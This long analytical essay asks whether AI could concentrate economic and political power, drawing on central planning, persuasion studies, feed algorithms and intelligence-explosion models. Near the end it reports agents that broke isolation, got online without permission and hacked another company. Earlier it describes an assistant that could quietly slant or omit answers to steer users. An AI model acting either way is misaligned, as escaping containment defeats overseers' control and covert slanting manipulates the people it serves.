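Oskar Lange, a Polish economist, replied in 1936 that a planning board could find suitable prices by trial and error. It would announce a price for copper and tell managers to treat it as fixed. The board would then raise the price if copper ran short and lower it if unsold copper piled up. It would not need to know why the shortage had arisen. In an essay published in 1967, after his death, Lange wrote that even trial and error had become unnecessary, because a computer could solve all the equations in under a second. He described the market as "a computing device of the pre-electronic age", a phrase quoted in Cosmos Institute's *AI won't fix central planning*.

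Friedrich Hayek had made the most influential objection in 1945, arguing that the figures Lange wanted to put into his equations would never reach the planner. Acemoglu (2023) retells Hayek's example of tin. When tin becomes scarce, its price rises, and its users economise without needing to know whether a mine has flooded or someone has found a new use for the metal. Much of the knowledge a planner would need is also local and short-lived, such as the fact that a particular lorry will return half empty this afternoon. By the time a planner had collected such facts from millions of people, many would be out of date.

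### How much computing a plan would need

Hayek's objection is about information, but there is also a question of arithmetic. In Shalizi (2012), in *In Soviet Union, Optimization Problem Solves You*, the planner has to choose how much of each product to make, within the limits of the available materials, labour and machines, so that the total value of the output is as high as possible. If all the relationships are simple proportions, this is a linear programme, a kind of problem that the Soviet mathematician Leonid Kantorovich studied in the 1930s. The best general guarantee on the number of steps is proportional to

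(m + n)^1.5 × n² × log(1/ε)

where n is the number of quantities to choose, m is the number of limits, and ε is the acceptable error. If m grows along with n, the number of steps grows as n^3.5. A thousand times more products therefore takes 1,000^3.5, or about 3 × 10^10, times as much computing.

In 1983 the Soviet Union made about 12 million different products. Shalizi generously assumes that a computer could plan for that many products in one second. But the plan has to treat the same product in different places as different products, because a coat in Smolensk is no use to someone in Moscow. With only a thousand places there would be 12 billion quantities, and one plan would take about 30 billion seconds, or nearly a thousand years. Having the board compute only the prices, as Lange first suggested, would be no quicker with known methods.

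The computer scientist Paul Cockshott and the economist Allin Cottrell, who have defended planning since the late 1980s, reply that this greatly overstates the work. Their main point is that each product directly uses only a small fraction of the others. A shirt needs cloth, thread and buttons, but no ball bearings. The planner can start with the goods that people are to receive, add up the inputs needed to make them, then the inputs to those inputs, and so on. If each round adds half as much as the one before, about a millionth of the total is left to add after 20 rounds. With 12 billion products and 100 inputs for each, those 20 rounds take about 24 trillion multiplications. A computer that does a trillion a second could finish in 24 seconds, if it could fetch the data fast enough.

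The gap between 24 seconds and a thousand years arises mainly because the two methods solve different problems. The quick method calculates how much of everything the economy must make to deliver a given list of goods, assuming each product has one known recipe. It doesn't find the best list or the cheapest recipes. Cockshott and Cottrell think planners could settle for an approximate plan and correct it by watching which goods sell. Shalizi objects that accepting approximation saves very little time, because the permitted error, ε, appears in the formula only inside a logarithm. Allowing an error of 10 per cent instead of 0.1 per cent still leaves a third of the work.

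That objection is correct for the general method, but his formula gives an upper bound for the hardest problems, and planners may not face those. Newer methods that exploit sparse data already solve some linear programmes far larger than those he had in mind. Shalizi has a better point about fixed costs. A flight from Moscow to Novosibirsk costs nearly as much with ten passengers as with a hundred, and planners can't schedule half a flight. Choices like this can make a problem far harder than a linear programme, and no general method solves such problems quickly. Even so, technology has probably reduced the shortage of computing power more than any other obstacle.

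### Planning inside companies

Defenders of planning often point out that large companies already do it. The economist Herbert Simon imagined a visitor from Mars whose telescope showed companies as green areas and sales between them as red lines. The visitor would see mostly green, because most people work in organisations where managers give instructions. Walmart, the American retailer, linked its stores to its headquarters by satellite in 1987. Managers at headquarters then decided which goods each store would stock, instead of leaving this to store managers, as Brynjolfsson and Hitzig describe.

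But Walmart plans using prices that it does not set alone. It can compare the cost of two suppliers, see what competitors charge and tell whether a product line loses money. It also has a fairly clear aim, profit. A national planner would have neither advantage. Walmart is therefore good evidence that computers can coordinate an enormous number of deliveries, but much weaker evidence that they could replace the markets around the company.

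### Knowledge, incentives and aims

Faster computers would leave three other problems largely unsolved. One is that people cannot always put what they know into words. The Cosmos Institute describes a bank manager who senses in a meeting that something is wrong with a borrower but cannot list the signs. Another is that competition creates knowledge that did not exist before. In 1979 Sony's market research found no demand for a portable tape player that couldn't record, but its co-founder Akio Morita launched the Walkman anyway. A planner with all of Sony's data would have had good reason to cancel the Walkman.

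People who know the facts may also have reasons to hide them. Suppose a factory can make 1,000 tonnes of steel a year. If its manager admits this, the planner will demand 1,000 tonnes, and one broken furnace will get him in trouble, so he reports 800. Soviet managers did this constantly, and a planner who computes perfectly from false reports still gets a bad plan. AI could make some lies easier to catch by checking reports against data from cameras and electricity meters, but an improvement that a manager had thought of and kept to himself would be harder to detect.

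The last problem is deciding what the plan should achieve. The computer cannot maximise output until somebody sets the relative values of towels, nappies and millions of other goods. People disagree about these values, and Shalizi argues that a dictator would face the same problem. He could overrule everyone, but Ashby's law applies to his mind too, because one person cannot have a real opinion about every product in every town. He would have to leave most of the choices to officials, or now to an AI system, which would make them in ways he had never considered.

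These are strong reasons to doubt that one centre can run an economy well, but much weaker reasons to doubt that it can rule a country. The Soviet Communist Party planned the economy badly, yet stayed in power for about seventy years. Its leaders could choose the country's wars and imprison their opponents without supplying the right amount of goods to each city. Poor planning did weaken them against richer rivals, so it threatened their ability to keep control more than their ability to take it.

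### Project Cybersyn

Chile's government tried a more modest kind of central management, Project Cybersyn, between 1971 and 1973. President Salvador Allende had nationalised many of the country's largest companies, and his officials invited Stafford Beer, a British management consultant who drew heavily on Ashby's work, to help run them. The historian Eden Medina has written the fullest account of the project.

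Factories sent figures on matters such as output, raw materials and absent workers by telex to Santiago, where one mainframe computer compared them with the expected range. If a figure was outside the range, the computer alerted the factory. Higher officials heard about it only if the factory failed to solve the problem within a set time. This was Beer's answer to the problem of variety. The centre could not deal with every disturbance, so he wanted factories to deal with most of them and refer only the rest to higher officials. The team also worked on a computer model of the whole economy and built a prototype control room, but neither ever guided the economy.

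The Cosmos Institute calls Cybersyn a version of Lange's idea, though Cybersyn did not compute prices or an optimal plan. Its most useful part was the telex network. When truck owners opposed to Allende went on strike in October 1972, officials used the network to find out which roads were open and direct the trucks that were still running. This helped the government keep supplies moving, but it could not fully replace the owners' cooperation, and Allende had to bring military officers into his cabinet before the strike ended. The armed forces overthrew him in September 1973. Cybersyn had run for too short a time, and in too much turmoil, to show whether it could have improved the economy.

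### Could AI move local knowledge to the centre?

Brynjolfsson and Hitzig think that AI weakens the strongest part of Hayek's argument. An AI system can learn from recordings of what skilled people do, even if they cannot explain it, and a company can then copy what the system has learned at almost no cost. *Artificial Intelligence in the Knowledge Economy* (2023) also treats AI as able to acquire and use unspoken knowledge. Self-driving cars are a good example, since philosophers once used driving as a standard case of a skill that nobody could learn from rules.

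The argument depends on who owns what. A café manager in a chain might learn what her neighbourhood likes to eat. If that knowledge exists only in her head, it makes sense for her to own the café too. She then has a strong reason to learn more, because she could keep the benefits even if she fell out with the chain. If the chain owned the café, she would have less reason to learn. But once an AI system has recorded what she knows, the chain can own both the knowledge and the café.

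Whether it should own them depends on two numbers. Let λ be how many times more valuable extra effort becomes when one owner coordinates all the cafés, and α the share of her effort's value that a manager could still obtain without the chain. With two cafés, central ownership creates more value in their model if

λ > 1 + 3α

If α is 0.2, coordination has to make effort more than 1.6 times as valuable. With N cafés, of which headquarters can process information from only K, the condition becomes

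λ > (N/K) × (1 + α(N + 1)/(N − 1))

With 100 cafés and the same α, a λ above 12 is enough for central ownership to win if headquarters can keep track of only ten cafés. If it can keep track of all 100, a λ above 1.2 is enough. AI that reads more information would therefore favour central ownership, even if coordination became no more valuable. Central ownership might also win when these conditions aren't met.

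Avi Goldfarb, an economist at the University of Toronto, accepts that this could happen but thinks the opposite could too. In *Artificial intelligence and decentralization*, he argues that much of a chain's unspoken knowledge is at headquarters, in areas such as marketing and supply, while the franchise manual already sets out many of the local decisions. If AI made the knowledge at headquarters easy to copy, the café manager might no longer need the chain. He also expects many people to have access to powerful AI, as they did to computers and the internet. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig grant that knowledge could flow outwards, but reply that central ownership would still prevail where the gains from coordination were large. The disagreement is therefore largely about who gets the best systems and who is allowed to record whom.

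Brynjolfsson and Hitzig's evidence is suggestive at best. In the 1980s a computer at the headquarters of Mrs. Fields, an American chain of cookie shops, told each shop when to mix dough and when to hand out free samples. In American retailing, the four largest firms' share of sales rose from less than 15 per cent in the 1970s to over 40 per cent today. Most of this happened before modern AI existed, and cheap imports and weak enforcement of competition law may explain part of the rise. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig leave future research to test whether companies that adopt AI later centralise their decisions.

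So far, 2026 has brought more arguments than measurements. DBx (2026), a post on an economics blog named after Hayek, quotes a July Wall Street Journal report on the AI company Thinking Machines. The company argues that gathering knowledge for a central intelligence runs into the same obstacle as central planning. This is a notable argument for an AI company to make, but it also supports the company's business, which sells tools that let customers adapt AI models themselves. The post adds that AI can no more replace markets than an abacus can. That comparison is hasty, because AI, unlike an abacus, can learn a driver's skill by watching him.

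The political effects do not depend on AI replacing markets altogether. In *The Turing Trap* (2022), Brynjolfsson argued that power is spread out partly because useful knowledge is held in many people's heads, where nobody else can own it. A worker whose knowledge the company needs can bargain for better pay and a say in decisions, but she loses much of that power once the company has a copy of what she knows. A reader who replied to the Cosmos Institute made the related point that the case against complete planning does not rule out a society far more centralised than today's. A small group could leave the price of coats to the market and still own the few companies whose systems had absorbed what everyone else knew.

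## Steering opinion and behaviour

A group that owned such systems could also try to change what people believe and do. Suppose a government wants support for a new road tax. It models how different voters would react, chooses which argument to send them or which news to show them first, measures the response and adjusts. Advertisers and political campaigns have worked this way for decades, and AI makes most of these steps cheaper. If the government can measure the response quickly, its model of the voters does not have to be very good, because it can correct its errors as it goes. Wiener's gun-aiming system likewise worked without anyone predicting the state of the grease.

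### Simulated audiences

Researchers test how well AI can model an audience by asking a language model to answer questions as a particular person would, then comparing its answers with that person's own. *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion* (Park, Zou and colleagues, 2024) did this for 1,052 American adults. An AI interviewed each participant aloud for about two hours. The participants also answered surveys, played games for real money and took part in five social science experiments. They answered the same questions again two weeks later, to account for people's answers changing from one time to the next.

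The study originally became known for finding, as *Conditional Endorsement* (2026) restates, that simulations based on the interviews reproduced people's answers to the General Social Survey, a long-running American poll, 85 per cent as accurately as the people themselves did two weeks later. The revised version uses a newer model and compares more kinds of information. Participants repeated their own answers 79.5 per cent of the time. Simulations based only on facts such as age, race and political orientation matched them 60.4 per cent of the time, barely better than always choosing the most common answer, which scored 59.3 per cent. Simulations based on both the interview and the person's other survey answers reached 72.8 per cent.

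A campaign that knows only the usual demographics can therefore do little better than assume that each person holds the most common opinion. A company with records of someone's private conversations could probably do much better, and it might not need many conversations. When Park and colleagues deleted 80 per cent of each interview at random, the accuracy of the interview-based simulations fell only from 69.4 to 67.1 per cent.

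Simulated people still differ from real ones in ways that matter for steering. Their answers vary too little and fit too neatly with their politics, and they are too easy to influence. Even the best-informed simulations overstated the effects of the five experiments by a median factor of 4.9. They ranked the effects well, though five experiments are too few to prove much. A campaign could use a simulation to decide which messages to try first, but the simulation would greatly overestimate how many people those messages would win over. In the games played for money, the simulations did no better than assuming everyone made the average choice, largely because the simulated players were too rational.

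Simulating groups takes less information. *Using AI to Simulate the Behaviour of European Populations* (2026) describes a model that can run on a laptop and needs no interviews. On the kinds of surveys it was trained on, the model correctly predicted the direction of differences between groups about 84 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. On new questions, it was less accurate than the models its developers compared it with.

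### Persuasion in conversation

Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025), in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, had 76,977 British adults talk with one of 19 language models, which argued for a position on one of 707 political issues. People rated their agreement with the position from 0 to 100 before and after the conversation, which lasted nine minutes on average. Compared with people who had no such conversation, their opinions moved 9.4 points towards the model's position, averaged across the versions of the experiment. The team estimated that the most persuasive combination of model and settings would move opinion by 15.9 points.

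Giving the model information about the person it was talking to added less than half a point on average, a smaller effect than many people had feared. Later training could matter more than the size of the model. The team estimated that ten times as much computing power would add 1.6 points, while two versions of OpenAI's GPT-4o that differed only in their later training were 3.5 points apart. Extra training also made a small, freely available model at least as persuasive as the weaker of these two versions. If this is still true of newer models, a group would struggle to keep persuasive AI to itself.

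The more persuasive models tended to be less accurate. Overall, 81 per cent of the models' factual claims were accurate, according to an automated check that agreed well with professional fact-checkers. But in the most persuasive conditions almost 30 per cent of claims were inaccurate, compared with 16 per cent in the average condition. The false claims do not seem to have caused the increase in persuasion, because a model told to invent information was no more persuasive. The number of claims a model made was the best predictor of how persuasive it was, and models that made more claims also made more mistakes.

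This study did not compare AI with skilled human persuaders. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) made that comparison in 18,978 conversations with 6,923 people, who were not told whether their partner was human. The best persuaders in each skilled group could win up to £1,000. The debaters, who included four world champions, voted on which issues everyone would argue about and had about eight hours of paid preparation. The team then gave 43 of the debaters two more four-hour sessions with a tool that showed what the AI would have written in their place.

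| Human persuaders | Average shift in opinion (points) | AI's lead (points) |
|---|---|---|
| 132 members of the public | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| 19 professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| 87 top performers from a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| 56 elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| 43 of the debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |

The AI's lead came mostly from speed, so it did not need any special insight into people to win. Debaters took about a minute and a half to write a 54-word reply, while the AI wrote almost 300 words in under a second and could make about 37 factual claims in a conversation. When the team made the AI write at a debater's length and pace, it made about 12 claims, and its lead over the coached debaters fell to zero.

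In another experiment, people could give some or all of a £1 bonus to the charity Save the Children. Canvassers from a firm that had raised money for the charity for seven years increased the average donation by 7 pence, and the AI increased it by 21 pence. These were real donations, but giving away a few pence is much easier than changing one's vote.

The effects on opinion faded. In the 2025 study, between 36 and 42 per cent of GPT-4o's effect remained after a month. In the 2026 study, the AI's effect fell from 12.9 points to 1.9 after 5 to 10 months, and the human persuaders' effect fell from 7.3 points to 0.4, too small to distinguish from zero. The effect on donations was also undetectable after about four and a half months. A single conversation in January would therefore have little effect on opinion by an election in November.

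In the 2026 study, some models were more accurate than the human persuaders and others were far less accurate. Whether people thought their partner had lied to them had almost nothing to do with how many of the partner's claims were false. The accuracy of persuasive AI may therefore depend more on the companies that build it than on its audience.

### Choosing what people see

A search engine or social network can influence people without arguing at all, by choosing what they see first. Hardt, Jagadeesan and Mendler-Dünner (2022), in *Performative Power*, proposed a way to measure this. Performative power is the largest average change in people's behaviour that a company could cause by changing its algorithm:

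P = max over a of (1/n) Σ E|z(q, a₀) − z(q, a)|

Here a₀ is what the company does now, a is an alternative it could choose, and the sum runs over n users or searches, each called q. The outcome z could be whether someone clicks a particular link, and E is the expected value.

*An engine not a camera* (Mendler-Dünner, Carovano and Hardt, 2024) measured how the arrangement of web search results affects what people click. More than 80 volunteers installed a browser extension that randomly rearranged their search results, and it recorded about 57,000 searches over five months. On Google, swapping the first two results reduced clicks on the original first result by 42 per cent. Moving it down two places reduced its clicks by more than half, and moving it down while adding advertisements or shopping boxes reduced them by 66 per cent. In 2017 the European Commission fined Google's parent company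 €2.42 billion for favouring its own shopping service in search results, and the EU's highest court upheld the decision in 2024.

Suppose people click the first result in 50 of every 100 searches, and the swap lowers this to 29. Performative power is then at least 0.21. It could be higher, because if the swap leads one person to stop clicking the link and another to start, the two changes cancel out in the totals.

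Hardt and colleagues showed in a simple theoretical model that performative power, a firm's ability to change people's behaviour through its algorithms, is greatest under monopoly and is reduced by competition and outside options. But power over clicks may not extend to opinions. Someone buying a kettle probably does not care much which link comes first, whereas many voters have held the same political views for years.

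During the 2020 American election, researchers working with Meta changed what some consenting Facebook and Instagram users saw. One experiment, described in *Like-minded sources on Facebook are prevalent but not polarizing* (Nyhan, Settle and colleagues, 2023), showed Facebook users less content from sources that shared their politics. Another replaced the usual feed with one that showed the newest posts first. According to IDDP's *How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior in an election campaign?* (2023), these users spent much less time on the platforms and saw more political and untrustworthy content. A third experiment removed reshared posts. According to the Niskanen Center's *Are claims that social media polarizes us overblown?*, none of the three changes altered political attitudes.

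These experiments may have come too late to measure the algorithm's full influence, since most users had already spent years with it. Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026), in *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, tested this possibility on the social network X in 2023. They turned the algorithm off for some users who had been using it and on for others who had not. The experiment had 4,965 participants, according to Scimex's *The algorithmic feed on X could be shifting political views toward conservatism*.

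Users who started using the algorithm became 4.7 percentage points more likely to prioritize issues that Republicans considered important and 5.5 points more likely to consider the criminal investigations into Donald Trump unacceptable. Turning the algorithm off did not produce the opposite effect. According to Gauthier and colleagues, this is partly because the algorithm had led users to follow conservative activists, and they kept following them after it was turned off. The experiment had no detectable effect on which party people supported.

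Even a short change to a feed can have some effect if it targets the right posts. Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues (2024), in *Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization*, used a language model to move hostile political posts up or down in the X feeds of 1,256 people for ten days during the 2024 campaign. This shifted participants' feelings towards the opposing party by about two points on a 100-point scale. Together, the experiments suggest that a feed can change what people care about and whom they dislike, but they give little reason to think it can quickly turn opponents into supporters.

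### Facial recognition and protest

A government can also steer people without changing their minds, by making them afraid to act on their opinions. In *AI-tocracy*, Beraja, Kao and colleagues (2023) studied whether facial recognition has this effect in China. According to ScienceBlog's *MIT study reveals how AI helps China’s authoritarian regime stay in control*, they identified 9,267 incidents of unrest between 2014 and 2020 from a database of news reports, and combined these with nearly 3 million government purchasing contracts from 2013 to 2019.

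MIT Economics' *How an “AI-tocracy” emerges* describes a cycle in which facial recognition suppresses dissent and also makes the country using it more innovative, which could give the government better tools later. The economists found that unrest led local authorities to buy more facial recognition. Weather that would normally bring protesters out then had less effect where the authorities had already bought more of it. The economists used weather in their analysis because it affects whether people gather in the street but has no direct effect on what the police have bought. Simply comparing places that buy facial recognition with places that don't would prove little, because they may differ in many other ways.

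Surveillance may work better when everyone knows about it. Laursen, in *China's AI-Tocracy Quells Protests and Boosts AI Innovation*, explains that people are less likely to protest in public if the police can easily identify them. Surveillance is therefore better suited to steering a whole society than secret forecasts, which often lose their value once people learn of them.

The study relies on news reports, which miss many protests in a country with heavy censorship, so some of the apparent fall in unrest could be a fall in reporting. Authorities that buy cameras may also tighten control in other ways. The study covers only one country, whose government already had a large police force to make the arrests that cameras cannot. Facial recognition probably makes protest rarer, but in November 2022 protests against pandemic restrictions still spread to many Chinese cities, and the government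 dropped most of the restrictions within weeks.

### From experiments to a whole country

A conversation persuades only the people who take part in it, and most people have little time for political arguments. If 5 per cent of voters had a conversation that moved each of them by 12.9 points, as in the 2026 study, average opinion in the country would move by about 0.6 points. If the effect faded as it did in that study, less than 0.1 points would remain after ten months. Such a shift could matter in an extremely close vote, but it is far too small to settle a society's main decisions. Hackenburg and colleagues point out that, for mass persuasion, the number of people who see a message can matter more than how persuasive it is.

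The participants were also paid volunteers talking to strangers. People may trust a friend or their doctor more than a stranger, however many facts the stranger offers. But participants in the 2025 study could leave after two exchanges and still be paid, and they stayed for seven on average, so they apparently didn't find talking about politics with an AI very burdensome. Telling people that an AI wrote a message may not protect them much, since earlier research found that such labels did not make messages less persuasive.

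Rivals can use the same tools. If both sides in a referendum have equally persuasive AI, much of the effect should cancel out, as it does when both sides advertise. Cheap persuasion might even help a small charity compete with richer organisations. But Hackenburg and colleagues point out that even if both sides had equal access, the company supplying them would still have power. It could decide which positions its models would argue for, and neither side could easily replace it if no other company had a comparable model.

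### If one group ran the assistants

The shortage of attention is a problem mainly for outsiders, who have to interrupt people to reach them. A group that controlled the AI assistants most people consult could reach them when they came with questions. Hundreds of millions of people already talk to chatbots every week, sometimes about politics. No rival is present in those conversations to reply, and the assistant may have detailed information about the person from earlier ones. The group could see how people responded and adjust the assistant's answers the same day.

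The assistant could influence users without arguing for anything. If someone asked it which charities work on homelessness, or what the main proposals for pension reform are, it could leave one out or mention it last, and the user might never notice. The search experiment suggests that even a small change in order can matter a great deal when people have no strong preference. An assistant could also shift opinion without anybody planning it, but a group that controlled the assistant could choose the direction.

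Repetition might make up for the fading of each conversation's effect, though the experiments did not test this. Suppose that a conversation once a month moves someone by d points, and that a fraction r of the total effect survives until the next one. Just after each conversation, the total effect then approaches

d/(1 − r)

If d is 10 and r is 0.4, roughly the share that survived for a month in the 2025 study, the total approaches 17 points. Repetition would add about two-thirds to the effect of one conversation and keep that effect from disappearing. This estimate may be too high, because people could tire of hearing the same view. It could also be too low if the assistant influenced them on many related questions or their friends heard the same view from it.

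Outsiders might catch the group. Neither Mendler-Dünner and colleagues nor Piccardi and colleagues needed the platforms' cooperation to run their experiments, and researchers could similarly ask an assistant thousands of questions and look for a slant. The slant would be harder to find if the assistant gave biased answers only to certain people, or only in long private conversations. Users who learned about the bias could switch to another assistant, if there were a good one that the group did not also control.

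## Whether a lead in AI would last

The lack of a good alternative matters to governments as well as to users of AI assistants, because a government with weaker AI may be unable to defend its computer networks against one with stronger AI. The power a small group could gain from AI therefore depends on how far ahead of its rivals it could get and how long it could stay ahead.

### How a lead could grow

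A company could extend its lead by using AI for AI research. If each better model sped up work on the next one enough, the result would be an intelligence explosion, with years of progress in a few months. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter et al., 2026) examines whether this could happen. Its 22 authors include senior staff at OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, and academics such as Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, who have warned about AI's dangers.

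The paper cites Anthropic's estimate that AI did 1 per cent of the company's research work with only high-level human supervision in March 2026, and 26 per cent in August. The AI workforce could also become very large. OpenAI has enough computing power to produce about 10 trillion tokens, or fragments of words, a day. Models use roughly 500,000 tokens on a task that takes a human researcher a working day. If future models were as good as expert researchers and needed no more computing power than today's, OpenAI could run the equivalent of 20 million researchers, though Chan and colleagues think the true figure could be ten times higher or lower. Leading AI companies employ only thousands of human researchers.

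A leading company could also earn more, buy more computing power and use it to train better models, but this does not necessarily widen its lead. Suppose one company has $11 billion worth of computing power and another has $10 billion, and each earns enough to double its computing power every year. The first stays 10 per cent ahead. But if customers move to the better model, the leader's computing power might grow by 150 per cent a year and the follower's by only 50 per cent. After three years the leader would have about five times as much as the follower. Outside investors can break this pattern by financing a follower they believe in, and a company such as Google can pay for its AI with income from its other businesses.

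Finally, the leader could keep its best model to itself. Rivals then could not study it or train their own models on its answers, a technique called distillation. But the leader would lose revenue that could have bought computing power. It might compromise by selling its second-best model and using the best one only for its own research.

### When a lead widens

Suppose that x measures the strength of a company or country, and that it grows at a constant rate g:

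dx/dt = gx

A company that starts at x₀ and grows at a constant rate g reaches x₀e^(gt) after time t. If two companies start at 1.1 and 1.0 and grow at the same rate, the first always stays 10 per cent ahead, although the absolute difference between them keeps growing.

*The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens and colleagues, 2025) describes a "dominance doctrine", which holds that once AI automates AI research, progress compounds exponentially, any gap can only grow, and even a small lead becomes impossible to close. Exponential growth does enlarge the absolute gap, but it would not give the leader the increase in relative strength it would need to overpower its rivals.

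For the ratio to widen, growth has to speed up as strength increases. A simple example is

dx/dt = x²

which gives

x(t) = x₀/(1 − x₀t)

If the two companies again start at 1.1 and 1.0, they reach 110 and 10 at t = 0.9. The leader was 1.1 times as strong as its rival and is now 11 times as strong.

The first company's lead in time has not grown. The second company reaches 110 at t = 0.99, 0.09 after the first. If one unit of time is ten years, the second company is about 11 months behind throughout. But the gap in strength between them grows from a tenth of the second company's strength to ten times it. So a group could become far stronger than its rivals without getting further ahead of them in time.

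The equation assumes that each company grows only from its own resources, with no trade, no copying and no shortage of materials or energy. It also cannot hold for long, since it makes the leader infinitely strong at t = 0.91. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) calls sustained growth like this a strong assumption, because frictions usually slow it into an S-shaped curve. A follower on the same curve would eventually catch up after the leader stopped growing, unless the leader had used its advantage in the meantime.

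*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (MacAskill and Moorhouse, 2025) applies the argument to whole economies. It uses a different formula, in which an economy's size at time t is e^(t²), and puts the leader one unit of time ahead of everyone else. The leader's economy is then about 20 times as large as the others' at t = 1 and about 150 times as large at t = 2. The paper claims only that a small lead would widen if growth kept accelerating, not that growth will follow this formula.

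MacAskill and Moorhouse expect growth to accelerate once robots can build robots and the factories that make them. In one of their examples, automated factories can copy themselves in two years and three-quarters of them are doing so at any time, so the number of factories doubles about every two and a half years. They also think a leader could make a temporary advantage permanent by securing rare minerals, sites for power stations or a large number of patents before anyone else saw their value.

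### Whether research would speed up enough

Chan and colleagues model AI research with a similar equation:

dA/dt = cA^(1 + λ − β)

Here A is the quality of AI software and c is a constant. λ measures how much a larger research workforce speeds up progress, and β measures how much harder new ideas become to find. If AI does all the research and its effective workforce grows in proportion to A, progress accelerates when λ is greater than β, or equivalently when r = λ/β is greater than 1.

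Estimates for three areas of AI research average 1.40 for λ and 1.01 for β. With these values, each doubling of software quality takes 76 per cent as long as the one before. If the first takes 4.5 months, progress becomes ten times faster after about 17 months, so a year's progress at today's pace then takes about five weeks.

On the same figures, a company four months behind would start with a little over half the leader's software quality and have only about a twentieth of it after 17 months. If r were below 1, the follower would gain on the leader instead. With dx/dt = √x, for example, a lead of 10 per cent shrinks to less than 2 per cent by t = 10.

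The evidence does not settle whether r is above 1. In two of the three areas, the 90 per cent range of the estimates includes values below 1. The data also come from years when computing power was growing rapidly, so some of the progress attributed to researchers may have come from more chips. On the other hand, most estimates leave out improvements that developers make after a model's main training, which could make the estimates of r too low.

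Even if r is high, research could go more slowly because experiments need computing power, training a new model can take three months or more, and some tasks may be hard to automate. Chan and colleagues say that AI has not yet raised productivity enough to trigger an intelligence explosion, though they think newer systems are probably getting close.

### Trade and copying

Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025), by Tom Davidson, drops the assumption that nobody trades. The United States produces about a quarter of world output. If the remaining countries traded with each other, they would form an economy three times as large and could outgrow the United States. A country or bloc would therefore need to produce more than half of world output to outgrow the rest. AI might raise the American share that far. If the share grew as much as Britain's did during the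 Industrial Revolution, it would reach about 70 per cent.

Even then, the leading country would need things that only other countries make. The machines that print the most advanced chips come from one Dutch company, ASML, and replacing it would take years. Forethought supposes that a sudden end to trade might cut every country's output to a third. The leader might accept this if it expected to recover quickly, or it might threaten to end trade to get better terms.

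Copying is a bigger obstacle, because a follower does not have to repeat all of the leader's research. Suppose that rivals reach any level of strength τ months after the leader, and that the leader's strength doubles every D months. The leader is then

2^(τ/D)

times as strong as its rivals. If both numbers are four months, it is twice as strong. If the doubling time falls to one month and copying still takes four, it is 16 times as strong. But if AI makes copying four times faster too, the leader is again only twice as strong. Faster research therefore widens a lead only if copying does not speed up as much.

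Forethought expects other countries to copy much of the leading country's technology. Most of the world's factories and workers are outside the United States, so American AI companies would compete to sell their systems' advice to, say, German manufacturers, and the new machines would then be in Germany. Davidson concludes that the leading country could probably outgrow the rest, but only with a large, coordinated effort to stop its technology from spreading. A small group that had already seized the government might be more willing than a democracy to make that effort.

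A commenter on the LessWrong version of *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* argues that secrets would become easier to keep. Once AI did all the research, no human employee would know enough to leak anything important, and the AI workers would be easy to control. Recent experience casts doubt on the claim about control, and a company that cannot isolate its agents may also struggle to protect its secrets. Chan and colleagues recount that in 2026 about 1,200 OpenAI agents, which were supposed to work in isolation, set up their own message board, got onto the internet without permission and broke into the AI company Hugging Face.

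The leading bloc might also split. Suppose 100 people each own an equal share of the economy. If larger economies grow faster, 51 of them can form a bloc and outgrow the other 49. Then 26 of the 51 can do the same to the remaining 25. People who foresee this may refuse to join. Forethought replies that a shared ideology could hold a bloc of countries together, and that a government could stop part of its own economy from splitting off.

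### Larger pools of capital

AI might also favour the rich without giving any company a technical lead. Vincent, Prewitt and Li (2025), in *Collective Bargaining in the Information Economy Can Address AI-Driven Power Concentration*, start from the fact that information costs almost nothing to copy, so its price in a competitive market tends towards zero. In the past, people could still profit from public information by interpreting it better than others. AI makes that skill common, but the money to act on the information remains scarce.

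For example, suppose AI lets anyone see from published research that a certain battery could be built cheaply. A student and a large manufacturer may both see this, but only the manufacturer can build the factory. Vincent and colleagues therefore argue that owners would do best by pooling their money and letting a few people or AI systems direct it. They call the extreme case, in which one or a few actors hold most financial and market power, a "capital singularity".

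Proponents claim, in terms of the growth equations, that larger pools of capital will earn higher rates of return. They offer reasons but no measurements, and acknowledge that past evidence on whether size improves returns is unclear. Size is a handicap in some activities, as it was for the Medallion fund. Owners who pool their capital also have to agree on who controls it. The argument is more convincing for projects with high fixed costs, such as chip factories and AI training.

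Vincent and colleagues point out that whoever has the most capital may still gain the most from free AI models, which weakens the common proposal to spread power by giving everyone free access to them. They want writers, researchers and other people who produce information to bargain collectively with AI companies over the use of that information.

### How large today's leads are

So far, no company has kept its lead for long. OpenAI's GPT-4 was the strongest publicly available model for about a year after its release in March 2023. By 2025, OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and xAI were overtaking each other every few months.

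Open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, show how quickly abilities spread beyond these companies. *Open-weight models*, a collection of reports by the research institute Epoch AI, put their average lag behind the best closed models at about three months in October 2025. In May 2026, Epoch AI put it at four months, or 8 points on its index of overall ability, about the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. Epoch AI also found in 2025 that models small enough to run on a home computer were at most a year behind the best models.

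These figures may be too low. *How far behind are open models?* compares public tests with private ones and finds that the public tests understate the gap by almost a factor of two. Comparisons of released models also miss models that companies still use only internally. If a company uses a model for three months before releasing it, outsiders are three months further behind than the comparisons show.

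The gap seems to be larger in cyber security. AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, estimated that GLM-5.2, an open-weight model released in June 2026 by the Chinese company Z.ai, was four to seven months behind the best closed models. It had found a gap of six to ten months for earlier open-weight models. CAISI, the American government's testing centre, judged GLM-5.2 significantly less capable than the strongest closed American models. On 16 October, Epoch AI estimated that GLM-5.2's successor, GLM-5.3, was six to seven months behind.

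A model six months behind the leading ones can still do serious damage. On 29 October Epoch AI reported that GLM-5.3 had turned security fixes for six releases of the Firefox browser into working attacks before users received the fixes. Each attack cost roughly $1,000.

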